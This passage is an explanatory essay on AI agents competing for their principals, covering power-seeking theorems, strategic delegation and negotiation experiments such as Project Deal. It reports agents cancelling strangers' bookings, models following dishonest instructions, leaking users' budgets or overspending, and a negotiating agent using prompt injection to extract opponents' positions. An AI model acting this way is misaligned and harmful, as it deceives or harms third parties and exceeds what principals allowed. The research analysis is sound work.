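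A player's POWER is the most it could get, so it is never less than what the player does get. The players' actual payoffs always add up to c, so their total POWER is at least c, and it is more than c whenever any player could have done better. In chess, for example, if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, c is 0. When two beginners play, each could win with the best possible reply to the other's mistakes, so each has a POWER close to 1 and the total is close to 2. As they improve, those opportunities disappear and the total falls towards 0.

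Stavrianos derives a principle of "power-scarcity" from this: as agents get better at taking their opportunities, one agent's gain in power increasingly means a loss for another. This supports the argument about rank, since a contest in which only rank counts is constant-sum. The theorem doesn't show that agents will try to gain POWER or stockpile anything. It also leaves out what rivals waste by competing. In Tullock's raffle, the rivals' combined payoff is the prize minus whatever they spent, so it changes with their spending and the game is not constant-sum. The theorem therefore fits dividing a prize better than competing for it.

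Few errands are purely competitive. Two people who want the same restaurant table, for example, both want the restaurant to stay in business. A follow-up by the same project, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, conjectures that power becomes scarcer as the players' interests diverge. It proposes a way to measure how far interests coincide, but leaves the link to scarcity unproved outside the constant-sum case. Turner has since objected to part of the framework. A note on the copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website warns that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an AI system's goal, because rewards during training shape the system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it aims at.

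### Unrelated goals that still conflict

In 2022 Harris and Simon Suo tested these ideas in simulations. They distinguished *terminal goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with something else. They first simulated one agent moving between neighbouring cells on a small grid. Its POWER was highest in the centre, where it could reach every cell quickly, and lowest in the corners. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had high POWER at every junction, but as its planning horizon grew, POWER became concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris reads this as a hint that far-sighted agents may compete more, since they value the same few positions. That fits the concert example, where a longer mandate made general resources more attractive.

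Harris and Suo then put two agents, labelled a human and an AI, on a grid of nine cells. The simulated human first learned the best way to act for each of many possible goals while the AI moved at random. They then fixed the human's behaviour, and the AI learned the best way to act against it. This imitates a world in which an AI system learns so fast that people seem to stand still. They calculated each agent's POWER for all 81 combinations of positions and compared the two.

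When the agents had identical goals, combinations of positions that were good for one were equally good for the other, a correlation of 1. When their goals were statistically unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5 rather than zero, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The human's POWER was highest when the human was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. In the version of the experiment that gradually made the goals more alike, the conflict over positions disappeared once the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

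The agents conflicted because the experiment made each one's reward depend on where both stood. Each therefore had a stake in the other's position, even though their goals were unrelated and they could share a cell and pass through each other. Two personal agents are in that situation when they want the same table. They mostly are not when one is looking for a plumber and the other is renewing a passport, so the experiment gives little reason to expect conflict between them. In the experiment, one agent had also adapted fully to the other, which could not adapt in return. Agents of similar strength might behave differently.

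In a later experiment in the series, one agent could stand at the mouth of a dead-end corridor and trap the other inside. A far-sighted agent valued being able to do this, but preferred keeping its own freedom of movement to trapping the other agent. That ability resembles a deterrent reserve, which can be worth having even if its owner never uses it.

### From useful to pursued

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind prove much less than people infer from them. He is responding to the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as money, would help achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they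 would pursue them to the point of catastrophe.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others for one useful thing. The theorems are mostly about usefulness, or keeping options open, and he finds no detailed argument leading from that to catastrophe.

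His objection to counting goals is the most damaging to Turner and colleagues' result. Most ways of shuffling rewards may favour avoiding shutdown, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Somebody who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, and most shuffles of the moral value of those acts would count against helping, but nobody concludes from this that a person with ordinary morals will probably harm her.

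Thorstad also constructs a counterexample called Dreamland, which adds to the model a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, in which case counting states is a bad guide to its behaviour, or designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. He also objects that the theorems give agents great practical ability but model their thought crudely, and that these agents have little moral understanding or motivation.

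Much of this critique targets a far larger claim, one that involves catastrophe. The claim about personal and corporate agents requires only that an agent hold a few more memberships and permissions than its user would like. The critique also leaves intact Thorstad's milder claim that general resources help with many goals, which is all the concert example needs. But his point that an agent may not pursue a resource just because it is useful still applies. The calculations show when a principal who cares only about tickets would want an agent to accumulate resources. They don't show that an agent will do so unasked, or that it should when its principal has other concerns, such as privacy or fairness to other fans. Among people who dislike queue-jumping, the best reply may be to hold much less than the formula suggests.

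### Gathering influence so that the user does not fall behind

Some AI safety researchers have argued that an agent should gather general resources for its user because other agents will be gathering them for someone else. The best-known version is Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It considers an unaligned AI, meaning one that is not trying to do what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a similar strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which is influence they can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds, people with aligned agents need not fall behind. Their agents can copy an unaligned AI's strategy up to the point where that AI would start using what it had gained, and then hand their own gains to their users.

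*Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* describes how this could work when an agent doesn't know which resources its user needs. In its example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel can absorb only one colour. If 60% of all panels bought are green-absorbing, the agent should put 60% of its user's solar budget into green-absorbing panels and the rest into blue. The user then produces the same share of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns, without having to predict it.

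In this example the agent chooses what to buy by copying its user's rivals. That protects the user's relative position, but the user may end up with things that neither they nor the agent had any independent reason to want. If every agent copied the average, the average would no longer reflect anybody's judgement about the sun. The method only determines how the agent divides a budget, and the user still decides how large the budget is. Copying the size as well would lead to an arms race.

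Wei Dai, a long-time participant in online debates about AI safety, objected that the assumption conflicts with *corrigibility*, which here meant respecting the user's short-term preferences. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and an agent that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them, especially if unaligned rivals exploit the mistakes. A user who insists on understanding what the agent does also cannot steal a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

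Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something like making the user money while leaving the user in control of it, or better still, "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He did not mean instructions as specific as starting a car company because such companies are said to be profitable. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In Wei Dai's view, Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that an agent would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

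Christiano answered that the narrow examples described ways to train an AI system no more capable than its overseer. The system people used would be more capable and would follow their *preferences-on-reflection*, roughly what they would want if they had thought it through. Users might want the agent to collect resources that would help them even if they couldn't tell which ones those were. Another participant pointed out that people often change their minds on reflection, so an agent that follows their reflective preferences may well displease them now. Christiano thought an agent that understood people well should be right on average about how much control to leave them, but he acknowledged that nobody has a definitive account of what someone's "actual" preferences are.

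This distinction matters a lot for everyday errands. A person who asks for a hotel in Leeds for under £100 has asked for one hotel, but on reflection they might be glad to have an agent with loyalty status at every chain and a friendly contact at each front desk. An agent that acts on the reflective preference treats a one-off mandate as open-ended, and in the concert example, that change makes general resources worth buying. Whether the agent has then acquired more than its principal would have chosen depends on whether the principal's choice means the one they made, which is much easier to check, or the one they would make after long thought.

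Wei Dai worried that a user's mistakes might hold back the user's agent. Carlsmith has since argued that good values could hold an agent back too, and that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways". His subject is the very distant future, including the settlement of other galaxies, but several of his examples also apply to smaller contests. One agent may be willing to lie, cheat or steal when another is not. The most effective strategy may cause suffering that only some competitors mind. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. Agents that think less carefully may move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

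The extreme case in Carlsmith's talk is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike an agent that wants resources *for* something, a locust will not hesitate to burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful competition, such as an arms race, which all sides would prefer to stop. He is fairly optimistic that better coordination can prevent much of that waste, but it cannot help against a locust, which likes the outcome. The remaining remedy is to constrain the competition from above, which also frightens Carlsmith because the power to stop dangerous competitors could produce tyranny or stagnation.

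The concert fans are in an easier position if all they want is tickets. Both would gladly agree that neither agent will buy a membership. But if only one fan's agent is willing to cancel strangers' bookings, the other fan can't copy the strategy without giving up a scruple, and the first fan has little reason to sign an agreement that removes the advantage.

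## How delegation changes what is pursued for a principal

In the concert example, each agent valued the tickets exactly as much as its fan did. But a principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose aims differ from the principal's own. A landlord who dislikes arguments may hire a stubborn letting agent, because tenants who know the agent's reputation give up sooner. Economists use the term *strategic delegation* for choosing such an agent in order to change what rivals do. John Vickers modelled it in 1985, and Steven Sklivas published a closely related analysis two years later. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked how the owners of competing firms would reward their managers if each manager knew how the other firm rewarded its own.

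### Two firms and their managers

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is a − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs c to make. An owner who runs the first firm in person earns

q₁(a − q₁ − q₂ − c)

and does best by producing (a − c − q₂)/2. The second owner's position is the same, so each produces (a − c)/3 and earns (a − c)²/9.

Now suppose that each owner hires a manager and rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only αc. The manager therefore produces more than the owner would, and the rival's manager anticipates this and produces less, because the extra output lowers the price. In equilibrium, each owner sets α at 1 − (a − c)/(5c). Each firm then produces 2(a − c)/5 and earns 2(a − c)²/25, which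 is 28% less than the owners would earn by running the firms themselves.

If a is $100 and c is $40, α is 0.7 and each manager treats a $40 unit as if it cost $28. One owner's profit is then:

| | Rival rewards only profit | Rival rewards sales too |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rewards only profit | $400 | $256 |
| Owner rewards sales too | $448 | $288 |

As with the agents watching the gym's booking page, the aggressive choice earns each owner more whatever the other does, but both earn less when both choose it than when neither does. Customers gain because the price falls from $60 to $52. Fershtman and Judd also show that if one firm has lower costs, the sales incentives increase its share of the output. This makes production more efficient.

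Each manager produces 24 units. An owner who took the rival's 24 units as given would rather produce 18 and earn $324 instead of $288. But an owner who went back to rewarding only profit would earn $256, because the rival's manager would respond by producing 28 units. The reward scheme is a best reply to the rival's scheme, even though the resulting output is not a best reply to the rival's output. An outsider who looked only at the output might think the manager was out of control, when the owner had planned the extra output.

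The same logic could apply to general resources. A principal who wanted a large stock to keep rivals away, as in the concert example, could appoint an agent that likes holding one for its own sake, provided that rivals knew of the agent's preference.

How much an owner gains from distorting a manager's aims depends on the number of rivals. A monopolist's owner gains nothing because there is no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion shrinks toward zero as the number of firms grows. In the example, managers treat a unit that costs $40 as if it cost $28 when there are two or three firms, about $35 when there are ten, and $39.41 when there are a hundred. Strategic delegation therefore makes more sense when two supermarket chains compete than when a hundred diners want the same table.

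It also requires a manager with some discretion. If the owners knew demand in advance, they could write contracts that fixed each manager's output, and the ordinary outcome of 20 units each would be stable again, because a rival cannot influence a manager who has no choice to make. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners are unsure about demand or costs and need managers who can respond to what they learn. People use AI agents for much the same reason, but an agent told to buy two tickets at no more than $80 each gives rivals less to influence than one told to get the best deal it can.

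### When a softer agent is better

If firms compete on price instead of quantity, the result reverses, and delegation helps the owners and hurts customers. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, again at a cost of $40 a unit. Each sells 140 units, minus three for every dollar of its own price and plus two for every dollar of its rival's. Owners who set prices themselves both charge $65 and earn $1,875. If they instead let managers set prices and can choose how to reward them, they penalise sales, so that each manager acts as if a unit cost about $47. Both firms then charge $70 and earn $2,100.

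The difference lies in how the rival reacts. When one firm commits to a larger quantity, the other cuts back, but when one commits to a higher price, the other can raise its price too, which helps the first. Fershtman and Judd conclude that an owner will set a manager's incentives so that rivals react in ways that help the owner. In their example, if more advertising by one firm would make its competitors advertise less, the owner should reward advertising or hire a manager known to be keen on it.

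When this rule is applied to Tullock's raffle, the result depends on the number of rivals. With two equal rivals, a slight increase in spending by one has almost no effect on what the other wants to spend, so neither principal gains by appointing a slightly more aggressive agent. With three or more equal rivals, the others cut back, so a principal gains by appointing such an agent.

Suppose one principal values the prize at $100 and the other at $25. The first can gain from having an agent more aggressive than itself, and the second from having a gentler one. Without commitments, they spend $16 and $4. If the first can visibly commit to spending $25, the second drops out, and the first gains $75 instead of $64. If the second is the one who can commit, it does best to commit to spending only $1.56. The first then spends about $11, and both are better off than without commitments.

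### Can rivals see an AI agent's instructions?

Strategic delegation works only if it changes what rivals do. Suppose one owner secretly starts rewarding sales while the rival keeps producing 20 units. The first owner's manager produces 26, and that owner's profit falls from $400 to $364. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, partly because contracts last long enough for rivals to work them out. Each owner in their model would want the other side to know its manager's contract.

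Later papers differ on how much secrecy matters. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. A rival who already expects a certain choice attributes any surprising observation to noise, so choosing differently doesn't change the rival's response.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that secret contracts cannot work as commitments if it is common knowledge that some contract would solve the usual conflicts between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, secret contracts can still have an effect. According to *Unobserved Delegation*, secret delegation can also benefit the principal, depending on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game repeats, and how likely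 the rival is to find out.

An AI agent's instructions are usually private. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) models each negotiator as a language model whose system prompt (its standing instructions) contains its principal's private valuations. An agent can say it has orders to walk away at $500 whether or not it does, so the other side can't verify the orders from the claim alone.

Agents also reveal things by accident. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of 10,298 examples to see whether agents protect their principals' interests. In a rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. Such leaks help the other side without committing the agent to anything. Huang and colleagues trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to reconstruct private facts from the models' replies, which cut leakage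 by 31 to 44 percentage points. This training protects principals from exploitation, but it would also make it harder for rivals to learn of an aggressive instruction that a principal wanted them to know about.

Rivals can respond to an agent's instructions without seeing them if they meet the agent often enough. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software agents that play the same game many times and adjust until no single fixed action would have earned noticeably more. Each user tells the agent what a unit costs to make, and can lie. In the paper's version of the quantity game, a is 1 and the true cost is ½. Honest users each produce 1/6 and earn 1/36. If one user reports a cost of 3/8, that user's profit rises to 1/32, because the other agent learns to produce less. When both users lie as profitably as they can, each reports 2/5, produces 1/5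 and earns 1/50. This is the same as Fershtman and Judd's result, although neither agent knows what the other's user reported.

Misreporting can leave both users better off than if they had been honest, as it does in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games. Their results describe very long runs of play, so they apply better to firms bidding for advertising slots all day than to two people whose agents compete once for a restaurant table.

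Full visibility could lead to cooperation instead of aggression. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Such a program can commit to holding back on the condition that the other does too, which a manager with a fixed taste for sales cannot do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) finds that simple programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. In the two-firm example, cooperation would mean that the firms produce less and charge customers more.

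A user's most visible commitment may be their choice of personal agent. Rivals cannot read the user's prompt, but they can know that Muse asks for approval before buying anything, or that another agent has a reputation for never giving way. To work as a commitment, an instruction must also change what the agent does. In Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with agents that traded for its employees, telling agents to bargain aggressively had little effect.

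### Serving the principal and working with other agents

Strategic delegation assumes an agent that does what its principal intended, but *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) also covers agents that do not. It distinguishes problems of *control*, in which an agent fails to act as its own principal would like, from problems of *cooperation*, in which the agents work badly together. Either kind can result from the agents' goals or their capabilities.

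In their example, two self-driving vehicles each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A vehicle scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 or 2 points respectively if both take the same road. The passengers have different tastes. Sourbut and colleagues give these scores, with the first vehicle or passenger listed first:

| Routes taken | Vehicles' scores | Passengers' scores |
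|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First autobahn, second beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First beachfront, second autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each vehicle scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first vehicle served its passenger properly, it would take the beachfront, and the passengers would get 4 and 6, the most either can get. If the vehicles instead kept their own aims but cooperated, they would take different roads for a combined score of 8. They could do this in two ways with the same combined score, so cooperation alone would not ensure the one that suits the passengers.

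Better control is enough here because the passengers want different roads, but it is not enough when people want the same positional good. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly, the principals can end up with almost nothing. Their proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both are worse off if both do. The principals' average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be 0.01 when 0.99 was possible. The four gym members whose agents watch the booking page have a milder version of this problem.

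Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. IAᵢ is 1 when agent i's preferences match its principal's and 0 when they are opposite, m̂ᵢ measures how strongly that principal cares, n is the number of principals and K is a constant. In the square brackets, w₀ is the agents' average payoff in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest average they might get if they also make mistakes, so the difference is the loss from incompetence. w* is the highest average they could reach together, and CC runs from 0 to 1 depending on how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieve. The factor r* converts the agents' payoffs into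 the principals'. R covers cases in which the agents, taken together, give some principals more weight than those principals' own preferences would.

In simulations of small random games, the principals did better on average as each kind of alignment or ability improved. Alignment mattered more than ability, perhaps because coordination is easy in a small game. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed behaviour.

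Sourbut and colleagues leave out how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, which is the subject of strategic delegation. This omission matters in Fershtman and Judd's price example, where managers who disliked sales were less aligned with their owners than profit-maximising managers would have been, yet both owners earned more. An agent's aims can therefore differ from its principal's without a failure of control. The difference can be a failure if the principal did not choose it, as when training makes an agent aggressive.

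### Mandates that name only an outcome

A manager's contract states what the owner rewards, but many instructions to AI agents name a result, such as a place in a class, and leave the means open. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied what people do with that freedom in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more money for higher reported numbers. Some reported it themselves, and others did so through one of three kinds of machine.

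One group told the machine what number to report for each possible roll. Another chose whether to train it on data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or someone who always reported a six. A third group only set a seven-point scale that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives these results:

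| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing its training data | About half |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

The less participants had to spell out, the more cheating there was. Rahwan attributes this to a "convenient moral distance" between people and what the machine does for them. The participants had no rivals, so the experiments show that delegation can encourage bad behaviour even without competition. An agent's cheating in a contest is therefore weak evidence that the contest caused it. The experiments also gave the machines nothing to accumulate, so they provide no direct evidence about money, access or influence.

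Other participants wrote instructions in their own words for a language model or a human agent. When the instructions were fully dishonest, human agents followed them 42% of the time in the die-roll task, and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. The humans could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, so many gave up money to stay honest. A human agent may therefore be unwilling to cheat for a principal, while these models were much more likely to comply. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 behaved similarly to GPT-4, but all four models are much older than those behind the personal agents of late 2026.

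Delegation does not always make people more selfish. *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* (Carne) describes experiments in which 1,225 volunteers decided how self-driving vehicles should act when self-interest conflicted with the good of the group. The volunteers tended to choose cooperation. People have to think about how a vehicle should treat others when they write a rule for it, but not when they set a scale to "maximize profit".

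A user who tells an agent "Get me into that class" may be willing to take a stranger's place but prefer not to say so, or may assume that no decent agent would take it. The gym user describes himself as the second kind. In the die-roll task, most people who chose profit over accuracy were probably the first kind, because the only way to make more money was to misreport the roll. But there are many honest ways to try for a place in a class, so the request alone is poor evidence that the user wants a dishonest one.

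People's reactions when they find out what their agent did are better evidence of what they wanted. The gym user tried to get the other person reinstated, while someone who had tacitly wanted the place would probably have kept quiet and gone to pilates. A developer can also ask beforehand by offering users a setting that forbids the agent from harming other people's bookings. A user who had always assumed that limit loses nothing by turning it on.

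The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was a user instruction that specifically forbade cheating in the task at hand. General encouragement to behave ethically was less effective. But users can only forbid misconduct they foresee. An agent that stopped to ask "Shall I cancel her place?" would solve that problem. The question might also restrain a user who tacitly wanted the place, because it would remove much of the moral distance between the user and the act.

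A principal who wants aggressive means without asking for them needs rivals to know that the agent is aggressive, so that they back down. But the principal also needs to be able to deny having wanted aggression, to avoid blame. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model did not face this difficulty. An agent with a reputation for winning could meet both needs, because rivals would know what to expect from it and its user would have asked only for a place in a class.

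## Negotiation between agents of unequal strength

The managers in Fershtman and Judd's model are all equally capable, but AI agents differ in ability, and a principal who pays more can usually get a stronger one. The best measurements of how much a stronger agent helps come from price negotiations.

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 gap is the *surplus* from the trade. Bargaining resembles a contest for that $40, except that the two sides can share it, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A stronger agent can therefore help its principal by taking a larger share of the surplus or by completing trades that a weaker agent would have missed.

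### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and their answers became the agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack, and their principals could not intervene. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had earned or spent.

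Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. The employees learned which market was real, and that the models had differed, only after answering a survey about all four.

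Users were assigned models at random, so the differences in results are good evidence of the model's effect. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

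When an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 benefit to a buyer of having Opus, but the two averages cover different mixes of goods, while the $2.45 estimate comes from comparing prices for the same item. Even that estimate covers only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that it may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

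Haiku users hardly noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave these answers while looking at the results of all four markets, and someone with a single agent in everyday life would have even less to compare it with.

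Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the results either. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic estimated their advantage at about $1, which could be chance. They were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The agents could follow instructions about manner. One bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its principal had asked it to.

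### The upgrade dilemma

Suppose a buyer and a seller both use Haiku, and either can switch to Opus for a fee of $1 per trade. The fee is invented, but the price effects are the ones Anthropic measured. A seller who upgrades gets $2.68 more and a buyer who upgrades pays $2.45 less. If the two effects simply add up, the price rises by only 23 cents when both upgrade. Compared with both keeping Haiku, the gains and losses are as follows, with the seller's first:

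| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps Haiku | $0, $0 | −$2.45, +$1.45 |
| Seller upgrades | +$1.68, −$2.68 | −$0.77, −$1.23 |

As with watching the gym's booking page, upgrading is each side's best reply to the other, but the two would not choose it together. When both upgrade, they have spent $2 between them and the split is almost back where it started. Neither would upgrade if there were no one to bargain with, just as nobody would pay for a better haggler in a shop with fixed prices.

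If both sides upgrade, both lose at any fee between 23 cents and $2.45. Above $2.68, neither would upgrade. In the real market, each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, so a price advantage of about $2.50 per deal would have been worth about $14 over the week.

The dilemma depends on people knowing what a stronger agent is worth. Since Haiku users did not notice that they got worse prices, some might never upgrade, and those who upgraded would keep their advantage. Companies that sell access to stronger models have a reason to point out the difference.

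The table also holds the number of trades fixed, although Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. If those deals were all new, giving Opus to every Haiku user in a mixed market should have added about 36 deals. The total would hardly have changed if Opus agents had merely reached willing buyers and sellers first. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 came from the real market, where every agent was Opus, and the three markets that were not real averaged 199. These totals don't suggest a large increase, but one of those three markets was also all-Opus, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the extra deals were new.

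Participants in Project Deal could not buy upgrades, so we don't know how much they would have spent on one or whether they would have bought one in response to a colleague's upgrade. The market lasted a week, so agents had little chance to build a reputation or return to counterparts who had proved easy to beat. Anthropic also did not try to make the market especially competitive. In response to a question, 46% of participants said they would pay for such an agent, but the question was about having an agent at all, not about having a better one than somebody else.

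### Stronger models in other experiments

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found a similar pattern in simulated shopping. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had nine language models bargain over 50 of them in every pairing. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

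As a baseline, Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargain against itself. Weaker models paid about 2% more when they replaced it as the buyer and received 9.5% less on average when they replaced it as the seller. The worst seller, GPT-3.5, received 14% less. These are changes in price, and the effect on profit can be much larger. A seller whose costs are 80% of the usual price loses 70% of the profit when the price falls by 14%. The average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million, so expensive homes affect these results far more than phones do.

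The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers, whereas in Project Deal it mattered about equally. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. If this held in real shops, a merchant would have more reason than a customer to pay for a stronger agent.

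Giving an agent more money did not help its principal. Average discounts generally shrank as the budget grew, and they differed by almost nine percentage points between some budgets. This is partly because an agent that cannot afford the retail price can buy only at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues found that agents with ample budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford. Some told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. A visible reserve deterred rivals in the concert example, but a seller who sees one has no reason to leave and can ask for more.

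Some agents also spent more than their principals had allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. Weak instruction-following explains this better than rivalry does, since the stronger negotiators mostly kept to their limits.

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic repeated its earlier experiment in a more controlled form. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved results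 by about six times as much.

The considerate agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that everybody would get a book, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*. Their principals lost very little as a result. A bigger problem was that the agents did not know what their principals liked. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because of this missing information, rather than because the agents traded badly. An agent in that position might gain more from seeing its principal's bookshelf than from any skill at haggling, even if every other agent were generous.

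Two benchmarks from 2026 support the finding that the model matters most. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. A model that accepted every opening quote would score 0.50, and higher scores mean prices closer to the supplier's cost. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. Scores differed about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 agents and found that the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much of the variation in results as the counterpart's model family. People with weak agents would therefore tend to do badly against most counterparts, not only the strongest.

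### What instructions can add

Both Anthropic experiments suggest that instructions hardly matter, but the instructions in them were simple. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) varied only the instructions and kept the model the same. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants could test and revise their prompts before the final round, in which every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations. In the chair negotiation, the two sides only divide a sum of money. The lease and the job involve several issues, so both sides can gain by trading one issue for another. For example, a tenant who cares most about the moving date can agree to a higher rent if a landlord who cares most about rent accepts that date.

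Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. Among completed deals alone, though, warm agents earned less and dominant ones more, and dominant agents also reduced the total available to both sides. Warmth helped mainly by preventing deadlock, so a seller with another buyer waiting, who has less to fear from deadlock, might sensibly prefer a dominant agent.

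The agent that claimed the most value for itself used *prompt injection*, putting commands in its messages that the other agent mistakes for its own instructions. This got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It did not win the competition because the ranking also counted the other agents' ratings of the experience, which put it in the bottom 4%. The winner analysed each negotiation at length beforehand and had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting its plans. It reached agreement 81% of the time and came in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created.

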